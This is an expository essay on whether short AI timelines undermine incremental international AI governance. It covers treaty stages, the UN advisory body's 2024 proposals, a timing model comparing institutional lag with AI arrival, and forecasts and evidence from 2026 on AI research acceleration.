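# Short AI timelines as an objection to building international AI institutions step by step

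## Staged institution building and the vocabulary of AI timelines

Many proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) across borders begin with weak institutions. Governments first create a scientific panel, hold regular talks or agree to share information. They leave binding rules, inspection and enforcement for later, when they trust one another more and understand the technology better. This approach is called incremental institution building. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations expert body, is the best-known example. It recommended a panel and a dialogue and put off the question of an agency with powers of inspection. The main objection to the approach is that AI with very large effects on society may arrive while the institutions are still at an early stage. A regime (a set of international rules together with the bodies that run, monitor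 and enforce them) is of little use if it starts work only after those effects have occurred. Judging this objection requires some terms from AI forecasting and treaty law.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable in scale to those of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and described three kinds of AI that would probably qualify:

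- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology, where that technology then drives a transition on this scale.
- AI that could do the work behind most full-time jobs, or most wages, as of 2016, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

On this definition, AI could transform the world through a few fields of science while remaining worse than people at much else. However, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four versions of the definition and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, since nobody has specified what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. People also can't measure effects on society until those effects have begun. Forecasters therefore often ask about something narrower, such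 as the automation of AI research or the arrival of AGI.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence (often ASI) is AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. AGI has caused more confusion, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to define it precisely in *A Definition of AGI*. They took a well-educated adult as the standard and scored AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities that psychologists use to describe human cognition. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, scored 27% and 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out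 that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, adds that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. A forecast of AGI is therefore hard to use unless the forecaster says which definition it relies on.

### Why a timeline is a distribution

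An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some defined level. A simple example is Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He named no expected year, and his forecast is compatible with thinking that arrival before 2036 is unlikely. The survey he found most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked AI researchers for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of AI able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. For the 10% mark, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. The ten-year gap suggests that the researchers disagreed widely, and Karnofsky suspected that many of the replies were off the cuff.

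Planners most need to know how likely transformative AI is to arrive before an institution is ready, and a single date doesn't show this. Suppose Anna and Ben both see even odds of transformative AI by 2040, but Anna gives a 5% chance to arrival before 2030 and Ben gives 30%. If governments can have an inspection agency working by 2030, Anna should think it very likely to be in time, while Ben should see a 30% chance that it will be too late. They have good reason to want different institutions even though both would give 2040 as their date.

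### The life of a treaty

Binding international rules are usually treaties, and treaties tend to pass through the same stages whatever their subject. *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Mace, Mrema and colleagues, 2021) describes these stages for diplomats, as does a handbook from the University of Eastern Finland and the United Nations Environment Programme.

In the pre-negotiation stage, governments decide whether a problem calls for joint action and whether such action is feasible. They review existing law and usually commission scientific analysis. In 1988, for example, two international organisations called for an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its first report, in 1990, supplied the scientific basis for the climate convention of 1992.

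**Negotiation.** An international body such as the United Nations (UN) convenes a negotiating committee. Preparatory meetings may settle procedure and cost. All the parties meet in formal sessions, while smaller groups of key players bargain in private.

**Adoption and signature.** The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the form and content of the proposed treaty text. States then sign the treaty. A state that has signed must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but in most cases it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's obligations.

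**Ratification.** A state consents to be bound by a treaty only when it ratifies it, after completing a domestic procedure that often includes a vote in parliament. This can happen years after signature. Japan signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gas emissions, in April 1998 and formally accepted it in June 2002.

A treaty **enters into force** when it becomes binding, usually after a set number of ratifications. Environmental agreements normally require ratification by 20 to 30 per cent of the states that could join. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, needs only five ratifications. It is the only binding treaty among the international AI instruments that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys. Some treaties also require particular states to take part. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties,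 including developed countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Such a rule prevents a treaty from taking effect without the countries that matter most, but it also lets a few of them delay it for everyone. An AI treaty that depended on the few states with leading developers would face the same trade-off.

The agreement on marine life in the high seas is a recent example of this lag. According to the United Nations treaty office, governments adopted it on 19 June 2023, met its conditions for entry into force on 19 September 2025, and became bound by it on 17 January 2026. It took almost 31 months to go from a finished text to binding law, not counting the years before the text was finished.

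**Setting up the organisation.** The parties begin meeting as a governing conference, appoint a secretariat, and often add scientific and technical committees. Many environmental treaties then rely on states to report on themselves.

**First inspections.** If the parties want outside checking, they need an inspectorate with trained staff, agreed methods and a right of access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a nuclear regime in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) contains the promises and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies them. The agency carries out its inspections under separate safeguards agreements, which 182 states have signed, according to the United Nations report. A state that had joined the NPT therefore still had a safeguards agreement to negotiate.

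Some treaties are designed to be built up in stages. A framework convention sets out goals, principles and institutions, and later agreements called protocols add specific duties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which set timetables for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. As UEF and UNEP explain, joining a convention does not automatically make a state a party to its protocols. Each new protocol must go through negotiation, ratification and entry into force, so a staged plan may repeat much of the treaty cycle two or three times before any inspections begin. Treaties can shorten this process, as the Montreal Protocol does by letting its parties adjust their obligations by a decision at a meeting, without the standard amendment procedure.

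### The case for starting small

Supporters of the staged approach start with what governments will accept. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls treaty-making "a painstaking process" that will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Early progress would come from nonbinding agreements and norms, known as soft law, which international organisations would gradually build into their work. Not everyone in the field wants to begin with soft law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts the advocates of regulatory thresholds, who mostly want treaties to enforce them, with a camp that prefers soft law and coordination among existing bodies.

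Environmental law gives the soft-law camp some support. UEF and UNEP observe that states find it easier to agree on a declaration than on a treaty, and that the declaration can become the starting point for treaty talks. Parts of the Stockholm Declaration on the environment, which had no legal force, later became binding customary law. Soft commitments can therefore become binding, but this example is weak evidence of how often they do, because there is no reason for a handbook of successful treaties to list declarations that produced no binding law.

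The argument from trust is that governments learn to cooperate through practice. The United Nations advisers hoped that joint work on AI skills and computing would create "habits of cooperation" and soften geopolitical competition, and that talks between countries that are not like-minded would lay foundations for times of crisis. They gave no evidence that this has worked for a technology over which the leading states compete. The idea appeals even to people who want strict limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a demanding treaty, but its appendix sketches a gradual route in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration and other states join later. The declaration would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The appendix presents this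 route as hypothetical and does not recommend it.

Another reason to build institutions in stages is that governments lack a shared understanding of what they would be regulating, because private companies develop most advanced AI and disclose too little about it. The Carnegie Endowment paper treats this shared understanding as a precondition for cooperation, and praises loose arrangements because they let regulation evolve along with the technology. Governments writing rules now might regulate the wrong feature of AI systems. Several rounds of scientific assessment should help them choose better, provided the assessments keep pace with the technology.

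Some supporters also argue from urgency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes three layers: domestic regulation, then bilateral enforcement through export controls and the tracking of AI hardware, and finally multilateral inspection on the IAEA model. It argues that waiting for the ideal treaty would leave a dangerous gap just when AI capabilities are growing fastest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly says the world is unlikely to move straight to a full regime for AI, notes that the IAEA is 67 years old and the NPT 56, and recommends "incremental, sensible steps" in the meantime. The speed of AI is a reason to take the first step soon, but supporters of the staged approach also need evidence that the last step will come in time, and the speed of AI does not provide it.

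### What the UN's advisers proposed in 2024

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, formed in October 2023, published its final report in September 2024. It made seven recommendations:

1. A scientific panel to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with extra reports when new risks emerge.
2. A twice-yearly policy dialogue among governments and other interested groups, where states could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents.
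3. An exchange for AI standards.
4. A network to train officials and researchers and give them access to computing power.
5. A global fund for countries that lack the means to build or use AI.
6. A framework for governing the data that developers use to train AI.
7. A small AI office within the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

None of these bodies would have the power to inspect a developer or bind a government. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in a resolution on 26 August 2025.

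The United Nations advisers explained why they kept their proposals light. They had concluded from their consultations that nobody had yet made a convincing case for an agency able to monitor AI development, check compliance and enforce rules. Member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and the advisers wanted something governments could realistically achieve within a year. They also said they did not know how AI would turn out, so they concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks.

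Their terms of reference nevertheless covered the functions, forms and timelines of a new international AI agency. They did not recommend creating one at that point, but wrote that states might need a stronger institution if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". The possible thresholds they listed were the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of emerging superintelligence. An agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The early bodies could help prepare for such an agency. The panel could commission research on the thresholds, and a later agency could verify compliance with any safety standards that had become formal by then.

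The advisers recognized a difficulty in this plan, warning that, given the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems, waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late". They proposed continued scientific assessment and dialogue so that events would not take the world by surprise. Early warning is valuable, but under the plan a warning would not automatically trigger any action. Member states would still decide whether to begin a formal process, and if they wanted a treaty, they would start at or near the pre-negotiation stage. The precedent the advisers chose for an evolution towards stronger rules is not reassuring, because it took 94 years, from the Hague Convention of 1899 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Although the advisers' mandate mentioned timelines, their discussion of the agency set no dates.

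In a sequence like this, the stages that could restrain a developer come last. If transformative AI is thirty years away, a panel and a dialogue may have time to grow into an inspectorate, but if it is five years away, they may be all that exists when it arrives. The plan's merit therefore depends on the probability, in a given AI timeline, that transformative AI arrives before the final stages are in place.

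## The objection stated as an argument

Written out in full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within years.
2. Binding international regimes take much longer than that to build.
3. In a staged plan, the protection depends on the later stages, which bring binding limits, inspection and enforcement.
4. Governments cannot compress the stages enough to close the gap.
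5. Therefore, a purely incremental plan is likely to fail.

A plan is purely incremental if governments begin each stage only after the previous one has succeeded. Such a plan fails if no working regime exists when transformative AI arrives.

The argument in this form has a gap, because it goes from the premise that transformative AI *may* arrive within years to the conclusion that the plan will *probably* fail. A 20% chance of transformative AI within five years would make the premise true, but a plan that needs five years would still have an 80% chance of finishing before it arrives.

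### Who makes the argument

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, comes close to stating the whole objection. He calls the United Nations advisers' 2024 proposals relatively modest and supposes that they eventually grow into something like the IAEA. He writes that this "could take many years or decades", judging by the history of international organisations, and that the result would probably still struggle with enforcement, agility and technical competence. He recommends a model built on widely held shares in AI companies, partly because it could start immediately.

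An older version of the objection appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations that Glenn, of the Millennium Project think tank, wrote when ChatGPT was new. He estimated that a treaty on AGI and a system to enforce it might take "ten, twenty, or more years", while some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty. These ranges overlap, so by Glenn's figures the treaty and enforcement system could still be ready in time, and he concluded only that work should begin as soon as possible.

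The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisers while they drafted their report, also raises this worry. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) reviews a book expressing hope that small, like-minded groups will settle norms that later become the basis for wider cooperation. He objects that "such developments take time, which the rest of 'us' might not have".

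Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, that if the world waits for perfect agreement or voluntary restraint, AI governance "will arrive too late – if at all". Their main reason is that the United States and China do not currently want any binding limits, whereas Bostrom stresses how long an institution takes to build.

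Supporters of the staged approach often agree that it is slow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concedes that its institutions "may take years or decades, but progress is incremental and evolutionary". They disagree with critics about how much time there is, whether governments can speed up, and what the early stages achieve in the meantime.

### The timing condition

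A regime is in time only if

**W + L < T**

T, the arrival time, is the time from now until transformative AI arrives. W, the willingness date, is the time from now until the governments whose consent a regime needs will accept binding limits. For AI, these governments include at least the United States and China. L, the activation lag, is the time from when they become willing until the regime works in practice. It covers negotiation, ratification, entry into force, the hiring of staff and the first inspections.

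The lag may continue after the first inspections if the rules are already out of date by then. Bostrom argues that if AI moves quickly from human level to far beyond it, governance that relies entirely on ordinary regulatory processes will fall behind, because drafting and vetting new rules takes time. A regime would then need to start early and be able to revise its rules quickly.

T may also be too generous a deadline. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. If monitoring became impractical two years before transformative AI arrived, a regime that relied on it would have to be working by that earlier date.

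As an invented example, suppose transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving within 3 years, 25% in years 4 to 10, 20% in years 11 to 20, and 25% later. If governments are willing today, W is zero and only the lag matters. A regime that needs 20 years is in time only if transformative AI arrives after year 20, which has a 25% chance. The chance is 45% for a regime that needs 10 years and 70% for one that needs 3.

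If governments will not accept binding limits for another 7 years, a regime with a 3-year lag will not take effect until year 10. Its chance of being in time then drops from 70% to 45%, which is no better than the chance for a regime with a 10-year lag begun today.

| Activation lag (L) | In time if W = 0 | In time if W = 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 25% | less than 25% |
| 10 years | 45% | about 31% |
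| 3 years | 70% | 45% |

The 31% figure assumes that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each of years 11 to 20. Cutting the lag from 10 years to 3 raises the chance that the regime is in time by 25 percentage points if governments are willing now, but by only about 14 if they become willing in year 7. If arrival is also equally likely in each of years 4 to 10, even a regime set up instantly in year 7 would be in time in only about 56% of cases, because in the rest transformative AI would arrive before governments were ready to act.

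Only the sum of W and L matters, so making governments willing a year sooner helps as much as shortening the lag by a year. This gives supporters of the staged approach a good reply, because they hope that panels and dialogues will make governments willing sooner. If so, the early stages are not simply lost time. If talks made governments willing in year 3 instead of year 7, a regime with a 3-year lag would be ready in year 6, and its chance of being in time would rise from 45% to about 59%. However, talks could also delay willingness if governments used them as an excuse to put off harder negotiations.

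The example also treats W as unrelated to T, which may be wrong. Chesterman holds that major change in the institutions of global order requires a crisis, and points out that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, similarly suggests that meaningful cooperation on AI may become feasible only after serious incidents. If governments become willing because AI has alarmed them, they may become willing only shortly before transformative AI arrives. If the alarm always comes two years before transformative AI, a regime is in time only if its lag is under two years, whether transformative AI is 5 years away or 25. Someone with long timelines would then have almost as much reason to want a short lag as someone with short ones.

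### Three conclusions of different strength

The strongest conclusion is that incremental institution building is futile and governments shouldn't attempt it. This requires all four premises in an extreme form. Transformative AI would have to be almost certain to arrive soon, and the early stages would have to offer no protection of their own and shorten neither the wait for governments to become willing nor the lag that follows. The invented timeline doesn't support this conclusion, since even a 20-year regime succeeds in a quarter of cases if governments are willing now. Bostrom doesn't go this far. He allows that the UN proposals "may serve useful functions" and says his own model is compatible with international coordination that emerges later.

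A more moderate conclusion is that governments should keep the stages but go through them much faster. This conclusion relies on the premises that transformative AI may come soon, that regimes normally develop slowly and that most of the protection comes late. But it conflicts with the premise that governments can't compress the stages enough. If that premise is true, hurrying will improve the odds a little at best.

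There is some evidence that building international institutions can be sped up. Chesterman cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action, but adds that the ozone problem is a poor guide to AI, on which there is no consensus and little willingness to coordinate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that some proposals favour treaties between two states as more feasible in the shorter term.

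AI might also speed up diplomacy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* describes AI delegates that could exchange secrets while negotiating, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest. But the paper also expects new treaties and institutions to take years to negotiate, and says even superintelligence might not shorten this dramatically. Faster bargaining would not remove the need for a parliamentary vote or for inspectors whom both sides trust. The most capable AI negotiators would also become available only when little of T was left.

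The least demanding conclusion is that governments should prepare the later stages alongside the early ones. It requires a substantial chance of early arrival, though it can be well below 50%. It also requires that regimes are normally slow and that the later stages matter. The premise about compression can be true of politics, so long as it is false of technical work. Governments that are not ready to accept limits may still let officials draft a treaty, fund research on inspection methods or train inspectors. This work shortens L and can begin before W ends.

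Several proposals take this view. Writing in TIME, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory argued that another breakthrough could leave AGI only a few months of training away, so a regulatory framework needs to exist beforehand. *An International Agreement* likewise calls for preparing measures that can be adopted quickly when leaders decide to act. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems. Three cases can't show how large this advantage would be for AI, but they suggest that early institutions can shorten the lag.

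Preparing early has a drawback, which Chesterman discusses as the Collingridge dilemma. It is named after David Collingridge, who wrote a 1980 book on the control of technology. Regulators can act easily at an early stage, but they know little about the risks. If they wait, they understand the risks better, but the problems are harder to fix. A verification method designed for today's large data centres could be useless if developers found a way to train powerful systems without them. Prepared measures would therefore need regular revision.

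### Early stages that protect on their own

The premise that protection depends on the later stages is too strong. Some early steps reduce danger even if no treaty follows, particularly where both sides fear the same accident.

A crisis channel is a good example. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If one country's AI system accidentally disrupted a network in the other, officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. The channel would be useful even if neither government ever accepted a limit on AI development, but it would not stop either country from building a more dangerous system.

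The two governments also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The name is misleading. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because he dislikes the usual term. The White House described the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, so any protection would have to come from what governments did afterwards.

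Norms on military AI can also have some value without inspection. In November 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Each country can apply the rule to its own forces and has a selfish reason to do so, since neither wants a software error to start a war. That reason is weaker where automation offers a military advantage, and neither country can currently check whether the other is complying.

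Exchanging information helps in a similar way. The staged route in *An International Agreement* includes annual confidential disclosures about high-consequence AI systems and advance notice of major training runs, so that one country does not mistake the other's rapid progress for preparation for an attack. Disclosure reduces that danger only if it is honest, and a government that learns of a risky training run still has no right to stop it.

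National rules may offer the most protection before any treaty exists. The first phase of regulation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation* would make companies notify their government about very large training runs, and eventually assess the risks before starting them. These rules would help as soon as they applied, and the paper expects only 5 to 10 companies to matter, so laws in a few countries could reach most leading developers. But competition limits how strict one country will want to be. *An International Agreement* estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. International inspections could reassure each country about the other, but in *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, trial inspections of data centres are the last of five phases on the way to an international AI agency.

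Some other early steps protect nobody by themselves but would make a later regime faster to build. Neither a register of AI chips nor research on verification prevents anyone from using the chips. They help almost entirely by shortening L, so they would be worth little if governments never become willing to build the regime or if transformative AI arrives first. A scientific panel is similar, although its findings may also persuade governments to act at home.

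The premise is therefore wrong about accidental conflict, where hotlines and shared norms can help immediately. It is much stronger for the danger that developers race to build a system nobody can control, because hotlines, disclosures and panels don't require them to stop. National rules can restrain developers, but only as far as each government is willing to go while rival countries continue development.

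Early stages can also lose support over time. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain summits produce voluntary documents for states to endorse. More than 60 countries endorsed the second summit's document, from 2024, but by late February 2026 only 40 had endorsed the third's, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Neither the United States nor China was among the 40. This counts against the hope in *Domestic frontier AI regulation* that existing structures will create pressure for stronger ones. But the two countries reached their own understanding on military AI nine months later, so even if a broad forum declines, the states that matter most may still agree.

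## How soon transformative AI may arrive

The objection assumes that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. Whether W + L is less than T depends on how likely that is, and published forecasts of the arrival date differ by more than two decades.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They assume that nobody deliberately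 slows development by much.

The group extended the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line and got July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report from using AI gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027, using only the simulated runs that matched the latest estimate of acceleration. The results fall within about 16 months of each other, but the methods share much of their data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

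The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), gives a far later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the panel's eighth round, from April and May 2026. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median date was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether AGI forecasts can be scored. Lee contrasts the panel with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining AGI.

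A simple model from Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, gives a date between these. In the model, which he described in February 2026, AI automates 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

AI companies have made some of the boldest predictions. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, predicted that "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this prediction in testable terms and put its probability at about 6%, though this was before the 2026 evidence of acceleration.

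| Forecast made | Source | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| February 2026 | Kwa, METR | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, with ability and cost thresholds | Median 2050 |
| October 2026 | Benaich | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
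| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. AI may automate coding before research, and research before the rest of office work, so a forecaster can expect one of these in 2027 and another years later. However, the expert panel's definition of AGI is fairly close to AI that can automate all white-collar work. It is easier to meet because it covers only 90% of tasks, but harder because it includes a cost limit. These differences are too small to explain a gap of about twenty years, so the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

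They also made their forecasts at different times, with the panel answering about six months before the strongest evidence of acceleration became public. The panel's median also leaves out a lot of variation. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 2050 is therefore compatible with a meaningful chance of AGI by the early 2030s.

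### Evidence that progress is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved the November forecasts more than any other evidence. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

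The factor of two is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways. The public therefore must take part of the conclusion on trust, although METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate and its staff had not expected such a large effect.

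Anthropic's own statements also suggest that transformative AI may arrive soon. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, judged on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. Outsiders can't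 check an expectation, so the statement is weaker evidence than a measurement would be, but Anthropic risks legal liability if it misleads investors in such a filing.

Public data give a weaker signal. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) took 161 as the current level in August, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, so the index rose almost as much in three months as it normally does in a year. But scores jump when companies release new models, and three months is a short period. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could still be read as showing a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise unchanged progress,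 but he thinks the results from unreleased models rule this out.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. In her account, AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

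Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises the figure to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. If AI keeps speeding up researchers and they keep improving AI, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

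That extrapolation depends on research having no stubborn bottleneck. A comment on Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's coding gains notes that if engineers spend half their time coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work that AI does not speed up, even instant coding could at most double their output. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about his assumptions. The assessment found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, which makes this one of the hardest findings for outsiders to evaluate.

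AI could also keep improving quickly on benchmarks without those gains carrying over to the rest of research. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to check, whereas real work often involves other people and unclear goals. Better tests may not settle the matter soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

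### How earlier forecasts have done

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most, but he also underestimated it. He predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, would be 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

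This record is a good reason to discount the panel's 2050 median somewhat, but it gives little evidence of how much. Todd's examples concern revenue and benchmark scores, and both can rise quickly while people still run AI research. The errors also aren't independent, because one unusually fast period makes every cautious forecast look bad at once. 18 months of results can't show whether a forecast for 2050 is wrong by three years or twenty.

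Forecasters with short timelines have also revised their views substantially within months. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. In August the group judged that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. By November it concluded that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Even its most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by then.

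A group that revises its view this much deserves credit for responding to evidence, but the revisions are also a reason to have less confidence in its exact dates. Lifland and colleagues say that METR's assessment influenced them more than any other source. Cotra and Mowshowitz rely on it too. If METR's estimate is too high, all three will have made the same mistake, so their agreement shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence for short timelines.

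In August, informed opinion already varied enough to affect governance planning. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's authors, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming that companies went as fast as was technically feasible. That left a 20% chance that automating even coding would take more than eight years. He has since shortened his timeline, but on this evidence it would be unwise to rely on a governance plan that works only if transformative AI arrives in 2027, or only if it arrives after 2050.

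### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the idea that AI will transform society suddenly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and their adoption by people and organisations. They argue that adoption sets the pace of social change, and that adoption will take decades however quickly the models improve.

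Their main comparison is with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings, production lines and working practices around electricity, which took decades. The authors expect something similar with AI, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. They also warn against treating the number of users as a measure of change. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

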